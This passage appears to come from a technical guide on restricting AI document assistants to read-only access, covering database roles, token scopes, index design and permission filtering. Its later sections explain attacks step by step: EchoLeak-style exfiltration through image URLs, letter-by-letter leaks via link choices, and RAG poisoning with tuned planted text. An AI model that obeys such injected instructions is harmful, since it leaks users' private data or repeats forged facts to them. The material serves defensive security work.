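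A role with only SELECT can still write indirectly, by calling a function. A PostgreSQL function normally runs with the privileges of whoever calls it, so a function that changes tickets fails when the assistant's role calls it. But a developer can set a function to run with its owner's privileges. If the assistant's role may call that function, a SELECT can change tickets even though the role has no permission to change them directly. The function is then a confused deputy, like the compiler in Hardy's example. An administrator has to find the functions that write this way and revoke the assistant's right to call them.

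A replica is a copy of a database that continually receives the changes made on the primary server. PostgreSQL's *Hot Standby* describes connections to a replica as "strictly read-only", which rules out even creating temporary tables. Elsewhere, a caller may be able to end a read-only transaction and start one that writes, as in Anthropic's server. PostgreSQL doesn't allow a transaction that writes to start on a replica. It also blocks commands that grant privileges, so nobody can use the replica to give the assistant more access.

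Even on a replica, certain functions can write to a different database or act outside the database. If the primary fails and the replica takes over, the replica starts accepting writes, including from sessions that were already open, if their role allows it. A restricted role still protects the data in that case, which is a good reason to use one along with a replica. Changes also reach the replica with a delay, so the assistant might miss a correction that an employee just made. For company policies, a short delay rarely matters.

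For ordinary files, an administrator can mount a folder as read-only on the agent's computer. The operating system then blocks every program from writing to the folder through that mount.

### The layers side by side

| Where writing is denied | Who enforces it | What it stops | What has to fail for a write to succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | The model | Some writes that the model would otherwise attempt | The model ignores or misreads the instruction |
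| Label on a tool | The client, if it uses the label | Calls that the user declines when the client asks | The label is false, the client ignores it, or the user approves a bad call |
| Tool list without write tools | The client or the MCP server | Calls to the missing tools | A remaining tool can write, or the agent has another route |
| Check inside the connector | The connector | Commands that it recognises as writes | The check misses a write that the credential permits |
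| Scope of the credential | The server that accepts the token | Everything outside the scope, by any route that uses this token | The scope is too broad, or the agent gets another credential |
| Privileges of the account or role | The store | Every write that the account has no privilege for | An administrator grants too much, or a function writes with its owner's privileges |
| Replica | The database server | All changes to the data in the replica | The replica becomes the primary, or a function writes somewhere else |

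The first four measures are easy to combine, but together they may add less than their number suggests. Suppose that each would fail to stop a given write 10% of the time. If the failures were independent, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. But they aren't independent, because one hostile email can both get the model to disregard its instructions and supply a command that the connector's check doesn't recognise. A role without write privileges fails when an administrator makes a mistake, which the email's author can't cause. The flaw in AWS's server that let attackers run programs, for example, required both a gap in the check and an account with excessive privileges, so customers with a properly restricted role were not exposed.

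### A configuration for the help assistant

Mușetoiu's support assistant combines several of these layers. It searches documents and about 15,000 resolved tickets, and drafts database corrections for technicians. Its connector uses a read-only account, and a second check rejects any command that would change data. A technician reviews each correction and runs it.

The review is necessary because models can produce dangerous drafts. Mușetoiu had a model condense groups of old tickets into 41 standard procedures, and 23 of the procedures contained destructive commands that didn't appear in any of the tickets. He discarded these procedures. In the new ones, the SQL is an exact copy from a real ticket and the model writes only the explanation. The read-only account would have stopped the assistant from running a bad command, but a technician who trusted the draft could still have run it.

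Suppose the company keeps its policies and supplier emails as files in Google Drive and its tickets in a PostgreSQL database. A suitable configuration for the help assistant would start at the stores and work back towards the model:

- **Tickets.** The assistant connects to a replica, through a role of its own that has SELECT on the ticket tables and no other table privileges. An administrator has checked which functions the role may call.
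- **Files.** Each employee approves a token with drive.readonly for the assistant. The administrator leaves drive.file and the editing scopes out of the app's settings and doesn't let the client request them later.
- **Connector.** It accepts one SQL command per call, rejects anything except SELECT, and opens a new database connection each time.
- **Tools.** The model gets tools to search and to open documents. It has no shell.
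- **Labels.** The server marks these tools as read-only. The company runs the server itself, so the client can trust the labels and needn't ask Maria before each search.
- **Prompt.** A line tells the model that it can't edit documents and should refer people to the owner of the policy. This adds little security, but it keeps the assistant from promising Maria a correction that it can't make.

The database is better protected against writes than the drive, because the assistant's database role can't write at all. In the drive, the assistant acts with Maria's rights, and she can edit many files, so the token's scope is the strongest barrier. The company could instead give the assistant its own view-only account, but it would then need a filter to apply each employee's read permissions. For an assistant that serves everyone, the drive.readonly token seems the better choice, provided that nobody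 can widen its scope.

The application must also stop saving the assistant's answers as tickets, because none of these settings affect the application's own credential.

### Testing that the assistant cannot write

Sending write requests straight to the store with the assistant's own credential is a better test of the permissions than asking the assistant to delete a document. The assistant's refusal reveals little about what its credential allows. Even if it refused 300 times out of 300, the true rate of compliance could still be as high as 1% (with 95% confidence), and an attacker would word the request differently.

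The administrator first creates a test policy in the drive and a few test tickets in a disposable copy of the database, and records their contents, metadata and permissions. The test then has five parts:

| Attempt | Required result |
|---|---|
| Read the test policy and a test ticket with the assistant's credentials | Both succeed |
| Comment on, edit, copy, share and trash the test policy with the assistant's token | The drive refuses each request because the scope is insufficient |
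| Add, change and delete a test ticket, and create a table, with the assistant's role | The database refuses each command because the role lacks the privilege |
| Repeat all these writes with an administrator's credentials | All succeed |
| Ask the assistant ten ordinary questions through the application | The stores contain nothing new |

The first and fourth parts are controls. They check that the drive is not refusing writes because the assistant's token has expired or the write request contains a typing error. In either case, the test would appear to succeed whatever the scope was. The fifth part checks for indirect writes, such as answers that the application still saves as tickets.

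Each layer needs a separate test, because a write refused by one layer doesn't show whether the others would have refused it. A replica rejects all writes, so a test on the replica can't show whether the role has too many privileges. The disposable copy therefore has to be an ordinary writable database with the same roles and grants, and the test has to start a transaction that permits writing. The administrator should also bypass the connector, because its check might reject a command that the database would have accepted.

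No list of attempted writes covers every possible write. The administrator can cover most of what the attempts miss by having PostgreSQL list the role's privileges, including those inherited from other roles, and by checking which functions the role may call. For the drive, the administrator can inspect the scopes of the token that the assistant actually holds, since the settings may have changed after Maria approved it. The attempted writes then confirm that the store enforces these limits.

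The result holds only for the credentials that the administrator tested. Before the test, someone should search the assistant's computer for other tokens and keys, and either remove them or test them too. The company should repeat the test whenever it updates the connector, adds a tool or changes a scope, and after a replica takes over from the primary.

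## Designing the index as a one-way copy

A read-only token still connects the help assistant to the company's real documents, and an administrator who picks the wrong scope can give it permission to edit them. The company can remove that connection by letting the assistant search only the index. Ingestion copies passages from the drive, the mailbox and the tickets into the index. When Maria asks about the laptops, the assistant retrieves the latest indexed copy of the returns policy. The model can't change the limit to 90 days in the original, because it has no tool that reaches the drive and no credential that the drive would accept.

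Let S be the state of the store when ingestion last read it, and g the procedure that turns documents into passages, embeddings and word lists. The index is then

I = g(S)

and a search depends only on I, the question and the user's permissions. Content moves from the store to the index and from the index to the assistant. It doesn't move back, provided that no other program saves the assistant's answers where ingestion will find them.

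Since ingestion can compute I from S at any time, the company can repair a damaged index by deleting it and running ingestion again. How much computation this takes depends on the type of index. A keyword index needs no model. For an embedding index, *BM25 Wins at Scale* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports processing 659 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to cover 511,959 documents from a simulated company. At that rate, 10,000 documents take about 13 million tokens. Some designs also have a language model extract a network of people, products and relations from every passage. The paper estimates that building one of these, LightRAG, for the full collection would take about four years with a single copy of the model running, so a company can't rely on deleting and rebuilding an index like that.

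### Three identities

A query service sits between the index and the agent. It receives each search, checks what the user may read and returns passages. Ingestion, the query service and the agent each get their own credential.

| Identity | Document store | Index | Query service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ingestion | Read | Read and write | No access |
| Query service | No access | Read | Runs it |
| Agent | No access | No access | May send searches |

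No component in the table can write to the document store. The ingestion process has to track which documents it has copied, and it should keep that list in its own database, because tagging the documents in the store would require write access.

The query service also has to know who is asking. After Maria logs in, the application can attach a signed token, and the query service reads her name from it. If the search tool has a "user" field that the model fills in, a hostile email could tell the model to search as the finance director. The query service would then return documents that Maria is not allowed to read.

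The three identities limit an attacker in different ways:

| Attacker controls | Can read | Can change | Cannot change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent, for example through a hostile email | What the current user may read | The answers in that session | The index and the store |
| Query service | Every passage in the index | The results it returns, until the company removes the attacker | The index and the store |
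| Ingestion | Every document its credential covers | The index, for all users, until somebody rebuilds it | The store |

Ingestion is the most valuable target for an attacker. Someone who controlled it could replace a supplier's account number in the index, and the assistant would give the false number to everyone who asked, even though the supplier list in the drive would still be correct. Answers should therefore link to the original document so that Maria can check the number before she pays.

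Ingestion is also easier to protect than an agent. It can run fixed code on a schedule, with no language model and no way for outsiders to send it requests. The main risk comes from the files it reads, because a flaw in the software that extracts text from a PDF could let an attacker take control of ingestion through a supplier's attachment. A developer can run that software in a separate process that holds no credentials and only returns text. Ingestion loses part of its advantage if it uses a language model to summarise each email, because a hostile email can then influence what the model writes to the index.

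A developer in a hurry may give all three programs the same key. That key needs every right that any of them needs:

A(shared) = A(ingestion) ∪ A(query service) ∪ A(agent)

The agent can then do whatever ingestion can. It can insert a false returns policy into the index and read the salary files there, bypassing the query service's permission check. The index's log records the nightly update and the agent's changes under the same identity. Three separate keys in one settings file are hardly better if the agent can open the file, as the PocketOS agent did when it found its token.

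### Delays, deletions and old permissions

Suppose ingestion starts at midnight every day and takes two hours, after which searches use the new version. An edit then takes between two and 26 hours to reach the assistant. If T is the interval between runs and d the length of a run, the average delay is T/2 + d, which here is 14 hours. Hourly runs of five minutes would reduce it to 35 minutes. A 14-hour delay rarely matters for a returns policy that changes twice a year, but it often matters for a ticket that a colleague updated this morning.

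Many stores can notify the ingestion process whenever a document changes, which shortens the wait further. But if a notification gets lost, the old version can stay in the index indefinitely, so a nightly comparison between the store and the index is still useful for catching missed changes.

Deleted documents are easier to miss than edited ones. An ingestion program that requests only the files modified since yesterday may get a list that omits deleted files. If it misses a policy that an employee deleted because it was wrong, the assistant keeps quoting that policy. Ingestion therefore has to list the documents in the index and remove those that the store no longer has. Passages within a document can be left behind in the same way. If ingestion split the old returns policy into eight numbered passages and a shorter version yields only six, overwriting passages by number leaves the last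 two old ones searchable.

Removing entries can also take a lot of computation. Many embedding indexes link each passage to others with similar embeddings, and a search follows these links towards passages similar to the question. Han, Chakraborty and Mehrotra (2026) point out in *Don't Stir the Pot! Authorized Vector Data Retrieval via Access-Aware Indexing* that removing all of a role's passages from one shared network of links can split it into disconnected parts and force a full rebuild. A developer can avoid the rebuild by marking passages as deleted and hiding them from searches, but their text stays on the disk.

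Outdated permissions in an index can expose documents. If a manager restricts a salary file at ten in the morning and the index copies permissions overnight, an intern who has lost access to the file can still find it until the next day. The documentation of OpenFGA, an open-source system for managing permissions, describes two separate synchronisations for documents from an outside store such as Google Drive. One copies the content to the index, and the other copies the permissions to OpenFGA. The second can run much more often because permission data is small.

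Labelling each passage with groups instead of people also helps. If the index lists "purchasing" as a group that may read a supplier's contract, and the query service looks up the group's members at each search, removing someone from the group takes effect at once. Only a change to the contract's own sharing settings has to wait for the next synchronisation.

### Recovering text from an index

An index is as sensitive as the documents it copies. Most indexes hold the text of each passage next to its embedding, because the agent needs text to read. *How we built a virtual filesystem for our Assistant* (Sumesh, 2026) describes how Mintlify, a company that hosts software documentation, rebuilds whole pages from its index. Mintlify's program fetches all the passages of a page, sorts them by number and joins them. Anyone who stole a key to such an index could do the same.

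Deleting the text and keeping the embeddings doesn't make the index anonymous. Suppose an attacker has the embedding of the sentence "The head of purchasing earns €94,000" and can use the same embedding model. If the attacker knows how the company words such sentences, 91 guesses cover every salary from €60,000 to €150,000 in steps of €1,000. The attacker embeds each guess and compares it with the stolen embedding. The right guess has a cosine similarity of 1, apart from rounding, and the others will generally score lower.

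An attacker usually doesn't know the wording of the text, but a model trained on pairs of texts and embeddings can propose a first guess. The attacker can then revise the guess, embed each revision and keep the ones closer to the stored embedding. This process, called embedding inversion, tends to recover more from short passages than from long ones, since an embedding has the same number of entries however much text it represents. Even a partial recovery can reveal a name or the subject of a complaint. The company therefore has to protect copies and backups of the index as it protects the original documents, and delete them when it deletes those documents.

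### Filtering before or after the search

When a user opens a file in the drive, the drive checks their permissions. The index has no such check unless someone builds one. The query service must therefore remove passages the user isn't allowed to read before the model receives any text. Telling the model to keep information such as salaries secret is too late, because that information is already in its context.

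The query service can search first and filter afterwards. It retrieves the best matches from the whole index, checks each one with the permission system, and passes on only those the user may read. OpenFGA, which can check a batch of documents in one request, describes searching before filtering as the most common approach.

Filtering afterwards gets expensive for someone who may read little. Suppose the intern may read 500 of the 10,000 documents, and treat each document as a single passage. If the permitted documents lie evenly through the ranking, one candidate in 20 survives the filter, so ten permitted results require 200 candidates. Han and colleagues call this ratio the inflation factor and use it as a measure of an index's impurity for a role:

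λ = passages in the index ÷ passages in the index that the role may read

rounded up to a whole number. Here λ = 10,000/500 = 20, and a search for k results needs about λk candidates. An index is pure for a role if λ = 1 and the role may read everything in it.

If the permitted documents are randomly distributed through the ranking, 200 candidates contain ten of them on average, but about 45% of searches will find fewer. Getting ten results in 95% of searches takes slightly more than 300 candidates. OpenFGA's documentation suggests retrieving two to three times the number of results needed, which is enough for an employee who can read half the documents. For the intern, 30 candidates would contain 1.5 permitted documents on average, and about one search in five would find none, in which case the assistant might tell the intern that the company has no returns policy.

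Questions about restricted subjects are harder still. If the intern asks how the company sets salaries, the closest matches are probably all in the personnel folder, and the one public page on the subject may rank hundreds of places lower. Han and colleagues tested this with questions drawn from material the user is not allowed to read. For a shared index with a filter, recall (the share of the best permitted results that the search returns) fell to between 0.90 and 0.93.

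A query service can also filter before the search, by getting the list of documents the intern may read from the permission system and comparing the question only with those. This always finds ten permitted results if they exist, no matter how many forbidden documents would rank above them. OpenFGA recommends it for users who can read relatively few documents. For the intern, the search doesn't need the network of links. Han and colleagues found that comparing the question with every passage was faster than following links in collections of fewer than about 2,600 to 3,000 passages. Wang and colleagues' collection had about one and a half passages per document, and at that ratio 500 documents would make about 750 passages.

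The drawback is that every search must include a list of the documents the user may read. For a manager with access to 9,000 documents, that means 9,000 identifiers, although group labels on the passages can make the list much shorter. A search that follows links between passages also works less well if it can visit only permitted passages, because the path to a good match may run through a forbidden one.

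The company can avoid filtering by building a separate index, or partition, for each role. The intern's searches run on an index that contains only the intern's 500 documents. But if 12 roles may read the returns policy, the company stores it 12 times, and ingestion has to find and remove all 12 copies when someone deletes the original.

| Method | Work per search | Storage | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
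| Filter after the search | Grows with λ | One copy | Too few candidates hide permitted documents; a skipped check exposes the whole index |
| Filter before the search | Grows with the number of permitted documents, if it checks each one | One copy and the permission lists | An old list hides or exposes documents |
| One partition per role | One small search for each of the user's roles | One copy for every role that may read the document | A search in the wrong partition exposes that partition |

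Giving each partition its own key has one security advantage over a shared index, where protection depends entirely on the filter. A query service that holds only the intern's key can't return a salary file, even if its code has a mistake.

### Partial partitions

A company with millions of passages may find a filtered shared index too slow and a hundred separate ones too large. *HONEYBEE* (Zhong, Lentz and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that looks for arrangements in between. The program starts with one index for everybody. It takes the largest partition and moves roles out one at a time, choosing the role whose move saves the most search time per unit of added memory. It stops when it reaches the administrator's memory limit. Roles with similar permissions can end up in the same partition, and the program copies documents that roles in different partitions share. A partition may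 still contain documents that some of its users can't read, so the query service still filters the results.

The program predicts that searching a partition of n passages while keeping e candidates takes about log(n) × (ae + b), where a and b are constants measured on the company's computer. Making a partition ten times smaller reduces only the log(n) factor. Most of the speedup comes from lowering e, because a purer partition needs fewer candidates.

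Zhong and colleagues tested the method on a million passages from Wikipedia, with 1,000 invented users and 100 roles. They generated permissions in several patterns and compared the method with a shared index that filters after the search. Each search returned ten results, which on average included 9.5 of the ten best permitted passages (a recall of 0.95).

| Pattern of permissions | Share of documents a user may read | Memory compared with a shared index | Speed compared with a shared index |
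|---|---|---|---|
| Company hierarchy, one role each | 3.6% | 1.4 times | 6 times as fast |
| Job functions, up to 3 roles each | 12.8% | About 3 times | About twice as fast |
| Random | 5.4% | 1.9 times | 1.3 times as fast |

The hierarchy gave the best result because people in the same department read mostly the same documents. There, one partition per role would have needed 3.5 times the memory and been only slightly faster. Partitioning helped little when permissions were random, because there were no groups to separate. When users had up to nine roles and could read 28.5% of the documents, the filtered shared index was about as fast as one partition per role.

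HONEYBEE's advantage grows with the number of results. For 100 results under the hierarchy, it was 13.5 times as fast as the shared index and used 1.24 times the memory. The shared index had to keep more than 3,000 candidates per search, close to the figure of about 2,800 expected from impurity (100/0.036).

Han and colleagues divide the documents more finely. HONEYBEE keeps all of a role's documents together in at least one partition. Their program, VEDA, starts with blocks of passages that exactly the same set of roles may read. It can then do two things with a block:

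- Copy it into a block whose roles may all read it. This uses storage but adds no impurity.
- Merge it with another block. This uses no extra storage, but some roles will then search among passages that they can't read.

VEDA copies blocks until it reaches its storage limit, then merges small ones where that reduces the average search time. It searches the pure blocks first. Suppose the tenth-best result there has a distance of 0.3 from the question. VEDA then briefly checks each impure block and continues only if that block might hold something closer than 0.3. It could stop after this check in at least 68% of cases.

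With 10% extra storage, VEDA answered between 8.7 and 42.6 times as many searches per second as HONEYBEE on one image collection and two text collections. That limit put HONEYBEE at a disadvantage, because its own best results used 24% to 40% extra memory. VEDA was still faster at larger limits, but by less. The paper is a preprint. Both studies used artificially generated permissions, so the gains may be smaller for a company with 20 years of disorganized folders. For users who are allowed to read more than 80% of a collection, Han and colleagues go back to a shared index with a filter.

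The help assistant doesn't need either program. Its 10,000 documents make about 15,000 passages, and a computer can compare a question with all of them in a fraction of a second. The query service can filter by group label first and then compare the question with every remaining passage.

### Searching the store directly

A company could also skip the copy and let the assistant search the store through a read-only connector. The store usually maintains its own search index, and it checks permissions against the current settings.

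| | Searching a copy | Searching the store |
|---|---|---|
| New edits | Appear after ingestion | Appear at once, or when the store updates its own search |
| Permissions | The query service applies copied permissions | The store applies its own |
| Several stores | One ranking for drive, mailbox and tickets | A separate search in each |
| If someone grants the agent's credential too much | The agent may be able to change the index | The agent may be able to change the originals |

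The study by Wang and colleagues shows how well an agent can do without any index. Its file-system agent searched a folder tree of raw files from nine sources, including wiki pages, emails and tickets, with three read-only tools:

| Tool | What the model supplies | What it gets back |
|---|---|---|
| list_dir | A folder | Up to 200 names |
| grep | An exact string | Up to 30 files that contain it |
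| read_doc | A file | The first 8,000 characters |

The tools reject any path outside the collection. Unlike a database tool that takes SQL, none of them accepts a command.

The researchers asked the same 500 questions at every collection size and added only documents the questions weren't about. The score runs from 0 to 100 and measures how complete an answer is, provided it is correct. They compared the agent with BM25 keyword search, which retrieved five passages once and gave them to the same model, Qwen3.6-27B.

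| Documents | File-system agent | BM25, one search |
|---|---|---|
| 1,144 | 77.4 | 74.7 |
| 6,980 | 69.9 | 70.1 |
| 21,614 | 62.6 | 64.9 |
| 131,876 | 50.9 | 55.2 |
| 511,959 | 30.7 | 50.5 |

On a collection about the size of Maria's company's, the agent and BM25 performed nearly equally. But even in the smallest collection, the agent used 226,000 tokens per question, against 5,800 for BM25. In the largest, it reached its limit of 80 model calls on 31% of the questions. The grep tool doesn't rank its results, so when a string occurs in thousands of files, the model gets 30 of them with no indication of which are best.

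The questions often contained exact names, which gave keyword search some help. When the researchers reworded about 150 of them, the agent scored 73.3 to keyword search's 63.9 in the smallest collection. The agent also did better on questions that required a complete list of facts, scoring 56 to 27 with 42,587 documents.

A further test gave the agent a BM25 search tool in place of the file tools. On 150 questions in the full collection, its score rose from 36.9 to 69.4, against 54.8 for a single BM25 search. It also used about a ninth as many tokens as it had with the file tools. Searching repeatedly helped the agent, but it needed an index to find where to start. The test used only one fairly small model. A stronger one might choose better search strings, but with the file tools it would still have to work from 30 unranked files at a time.

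The company can combine the two methods by searching the copy and then checking the originals. After the query service finds ten passages, a separate program opens the current version of each document with Maria's read-only token. If someone has deleted the document or withdrawn her access, the request fails and the program drops the passage. If someone has edited it, the assistant gets the new text. This adds up to ten requests per search and again requires a credential for the store, although the agent never holds it. The search still can't find a document that ingestion hasn't copied yet.

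### A file system made from an index

Models that write code use file commands often, and Mintlify found these commands useful for reading documentation too. Its assistant used to retrieve only the passages that best matched a question. According to Sumesh, it got stuck when the answer was spread over several pages or when the user needed an exact piece of code that the search had ranked too low to be retrieved. With file commands, the assistant can list a section, open a whole page or search for an exact string.

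Mintlify first considered giving each conversation a real file system in an isolated virtual machine. Starting one and copying the files took about 46 seconds, while the user waited for an answer. At 850,000 conversations a month, even small machines would have cost more than $70,000 a year.

Its engineers instead wrote ChromaFs, a program that imitates a file system using the existing search index, with no disk behind it. The model writes ordinary shell commands, which a simulated shell interprets. To list a folder with "ls", ChromaFs reads from a list of paths in memory. To open a page with "cat", it fetches the page's passages from the index and joins them. For "grep", it searches the index for pages that might contain the string, then checks those pages for exact matches. A session starts in about a tenth of a second.

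ChromaFs also filters pages before the search. The list of paths records which groups may read each page, and ChromaFs removes any page the current user isn't allowed to read before the model gets the list. It applies the same filter to later searches of the index. In Mintlify's example, only the admin and billing groups may read a page called "internal/billing", and a user in neither group can't see that it exists. ChromaFs caches the list to save time, so changes to permissions may not take effect until the cache updates.

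In the shell Mintlify uses, any command to save a file, create a folder, delete something or otherwise write returns the error a real read-only disk would give. Unlike a real shell, it has only the commands its developers implemented, and its four functions for writing do nothing but return that error. So one conversation can't change what the next one reads, and Mintlify has nothing to clean up afterwards.

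In the three-identity design, ChromaFs is the query service. It connects to the database with a key, but Sumesh doesn't specify what that key permits. If it also permits writes, only ChromaFs's code prevents an agent from changing the documentation that every later user's assistant reads.

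## What a read-only agent can still do

Read-only access stops the help assistant from changing the returns policy, but the assistant may still send the text it reads to an outsider. If it reads a forged document, it may repeat the contents to Maria as fact or act on them with another tool, such as one that sends email.

### Three conditions for data theft

Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, lists three conditions that together let an attacker steal data through an agent:

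- The agent can read private data.
- The agent reads untrusted content, which means text or images that an attacker can control.
- The agent can communicate with the outside world in a way that could carry the data to the attacker.

The help assistant meets the first condition when it reads supplier contracts and the second when it reads suppliers' emails. Both require only read access. The third requires a way to send data out of the company, but not permission to change a document. A web address can contain text, and whoever runs the server at that address can record it. If the assistant's answer includes an image from an outside server, Maria's browser requests the image when it displays the answer, and the request sends that server whatever text the model put in the address. Willison also counts tools that make web requests and links that a user might click as ways to send data out.

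Bell and LaPadula's model would forbid such a request, because the request moves confidential text to a less confidential place. A "files:read" token doesn't impose that restriction. A permission filter wouldn't stop the request either, because Maria is allowed to read the contract and the attacker gets it through her session.

Willison argues that models can't reliably distinguish instructions by source, so the only dependable protection is to remove one of the conditions. He distrusts filters advertised as catching 95% of attacks, since an attacker can keep trying until one gets through.

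### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers from a company's mailboxes, files, internal sites and chats, met all three conditions in 2025. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, describes how researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security firm Aim Security, got data out of it:

1. The attacker emails an employee. Microsoft had a classifier to detect prompt injections, but the researchers worded their email like ordinary instructions to a colleague.
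2. The employee later asks Copilot about a work topic. The email mentions several common topics, so Copilot's search retrieves it.
3. The model follows the email's instructions and puts the most sensitive information in its context into the address of an image.
4. Copilot should remove outside links and images from its answers, but it doesn't recognise the way the model has written this one.
5. The browser loads images only from approved domains. One of these hosts a Microsoft service that fetches content from other sites, so the browser contacts the service, and the service passes the data to the attacker's server.

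The employee had to ask a question but didn't have to open the email or click on anything. The email also contained an instruction for the model not to mention the email as a source, so the employee had little reason to be suspicious of the answer.

Neither the attacker nor Copilot changed any existing document. The only write to the company's store was the incoming email, which anyone who knew the employee's address could have sent. The attack could leak anything in Copilot's context, including the chat history and the documents it had retrieved, so what leaked depended partly on what the employee had asked about. According to Ravia, no setting available to administrators would have prevented the attack.

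In a 2025 post with the same title as Ravia's article, Willison writes that Aim Labs reported the flaw to Microsoft in January. According to Information Security Buzz, Microsoft fixed it on its own servers in May, so customers had nothing to install. Ravia doesn't explain which of the five steps Microsoft changed. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10 and that Microsoft said nobody had exploited it in a real attack. The timeline in *EchoLeak* (2025), a case study of the flaw, also lists no such attack.

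### Leaks found in 2026

Researchers have continued to find similar flaws, several of which appear in Willison's *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*:

| Product and month | What could leak | Route out |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork, January | Files the agent could read | An upload to the attacker's own account at Anthropic, whose domain was on the approved list |
| Microsoft Copilot Cowork, May | Download links for the user's files | Outside images in emails that the agent sent to the user's own inbox |
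| Claude chat, July | The user's name, city and employer | The agent's choice of links on the attacker's website |

Only the Copilot Cowork attack needed write access to the user's store, and read-only access to the mailbox would have closed that route.

In the July attack, Claude only read web pages. Its page-fetching tool could open addresses that the user had typed, that a search had returned, or that appeared on a page it had already opened. Ayush Paul, who found the flaw, built a website whose links let Claude spell out information letter by letter. Each choice among 26 links reveals one letter to the site's owner, or up to log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, so a ten-letter name takes ten page views. An agent can therefore send data to an attacker by reading pages from a server the attacker controls. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following links on pages it has fetched.

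Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), published on June 4, describes another disclosure flaw. Microsoft rated the flaw critical, reported that nobody had exploited it, and fixed it without any action by customers. It scored the effect on confidentiality as high and on integrity as none, so a flaw can be serious even if it changes no data. Microsoft has also fixed a further disclosure flaw in the same product, described in *CVE-2026-26129 M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability*.

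Some evidence also goes against Willison's view that only removing a condition is enough. Anthropic commissioned a test of Claude Code's auto mode, in which software decides whether to allow an action instead of asking the user. None of 720 injection attempts across 72 scenarios succeeded against three recent Claude models. Willison wants more independent confirmation. The test covered a coding agent, so it doesn't show how safe a document assistant without that software would be.

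### A definition of poisoning

Poisoning can cause harm even if no data leaves the company. Let D be the documents that the assistant can search, P the documents that an attacker adds, q the question the attacker has chosen, and a* the false answer the attacker wants. The assistant now searches D′ = D ∪ P. With R for the search and G for the model, the attack succeeds if

R(q, D′) ∩ P ≠ ∅ and G(q, R(q, D′)) asserts a*,

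provided that the assistant didn't already give that answer when it searched D alone. If q is Maria's question about returning laptops, P might be a single forged policy and a* "90 days".

Arzanipour and colleagues require only the first part, that the search returns a planted document. Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *ToxicRAG*, add the changed answer. The chance of success is then

Pr(success) = Pr(search returns P) × Pr(answer becomes a* | search returns P)

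Neither factor depends on whether the assistant can write.

### Whether the search finds planted text

In many laboratory attacks, researchers place the hostile text directly in the model's context. In *Overcoming the Retrieval Barrier*, Chang, Bao and colleagues (2026) tested whether a search would retrieve it. They used 11 public collections with between 26,000 and 8.8 million documents, took 100 questions from each, and planted one document per question. The planted text was an order to answer "Yes" to everything, and on its own it never appeared among the top five results.

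This changed when a program added about ten tokens to bring the text's embedding closer to the question's. The search then almost always returned the text in most collections. In the harder ones, adding about 15 tokens typically got the text returned more than 80% of the time. Generating the extra tokens cost as little as $0.21 per question.

The size of the collection made no visible difference. How closely the genuine documents matched the question mattered more, because the planted text had to outrank them. A question that the company's documents answer clearly is therefore probably harder to attack than one they barely address.

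The attacker has to predict the question and have access to a suitable embedding model. Text tuned for one small Qwen model reached the top five results only 10% of the time when the search used OpenAI's embeddings. Chang and colleagues didn't test searches that combine embeddings with keywords or re-rank the results, and either method might stop many of these texts.

A search about returns is more likely to retrieve a forged returns policy than an instruction to answer "Yes", because the forged policy is about the right subject. The false documents in ToxicRAG, for example, used no information about the search system.

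### How often one false document changes the answer

Lu and colleagues gave the attacker one document per question, which presented the false answer as an update that had replaced the accepted one. They tested four openly available models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on 100 questions from each of three public question sets. The model received five retrieved passages each time.

| Question set | Genuine passages | Planted share of the collection | Successful attacks, by model |
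|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 115 to 127 | About 45% | 86% to 91% |
| HotpotQA | 200 | 33% | 74% to 80% |
| MS MARCO | 9,139 | 1.1% | 61% to 63% |

The high rates in the first two sets partly reflect tiny collections, because the researchers indexed only passages linked to the chosen questions rather than the millions of documents in the full versions. MS MARCO is closer in size to the help assistant's 10,000 documents. There, the attacker's main obstacle was getting a planted document into the top five results, which happened for 66% of questions. If the model gave the false answer only when it had read the matching document, it gave that answer in at least 61/66 ≈ 92% of the cases where it read one.

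The exact percentages are uncertain because each comes from a single run. In a later test with the same stated settings, one model's rate was 71% instead of 88% on Natural Questions and 70% instead of 80% on HotpotQA. A DeepSeek model both wrote the false documents and judged the answers. The researchers tested no defences and none of the largest current models, so the study is good evidence that one false document can fool a model, but it doesn't show how often the best models would be fooled.

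### Agents that act on false documents

A stronger model may still believe a false claim it cannot check. Park, Choi and Nam (2026), in *Poisoned Playbooks*, tested this with agents that look for security flaws in software. These agents read published accounts of earlier attacks to decide what to try. The researchers wrote false accounts, typically claiming that a real flaw was harmless or that the working approach would fail. Each account took 30 to 60 minutes to write.

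On 11 real vulnerabilities, Opus 4.6 responded as follows:

| Vulnerabilities | Agent accepted the false claim |
|---|---|
| Well documented | 0 of 3 |
| Newer than the model's training data, and the model couldn't check the claim | 7 of 7 |
| Newer, but the model knew enough about the software | 0 of 1 |

An earlier model had accepted the claim in the last case. In separate practice challenges, GPT-5.3 and Gemini 3.0 Pro also accepted all nine false claims they were given when they had no competing account. But an agent with source code that contradicted the claim could read the false account and reject it.

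Park and colleagues conclude that acceptance depends on whether the agent can refute a claim from the material it is given or from its own knowledge. This is plausible, but they classified the real vulnerabilities partly by how the agent had responded, so these results can't independently confirm the explanation. They also withheld correct accounts in some tests, so those tests are closer to a worst case.

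In five challenges where the agent could go back to the source code, acceptance fell from 100% to about zero when the agent was told to separate claims it could check from those it couldn't. Retrieving several sources also helped, but only if one of them was correct. If a company has no other record of a supplier's return period, the agent may find nothing to contradict a forged email announcing a new one.

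An agent that wrongly calls a flaw harmless can do serious damage without write access, because the company may leave the flaw unrepaired. To limit this risk, Park and colleagues recommend that operators treat any plan that depends on one uncheckable claim as provisional and have a person review it.

### Harm through other tools

An agent with read-only access to documents may have other tools that can do harm directly. Chang and colleagues gave an agent tools to search one person's mailbox, look up contacts, send email and run programs. The mailbox came from the public Enron collection, and they planted one hostile email for each of ten ordinary questions.

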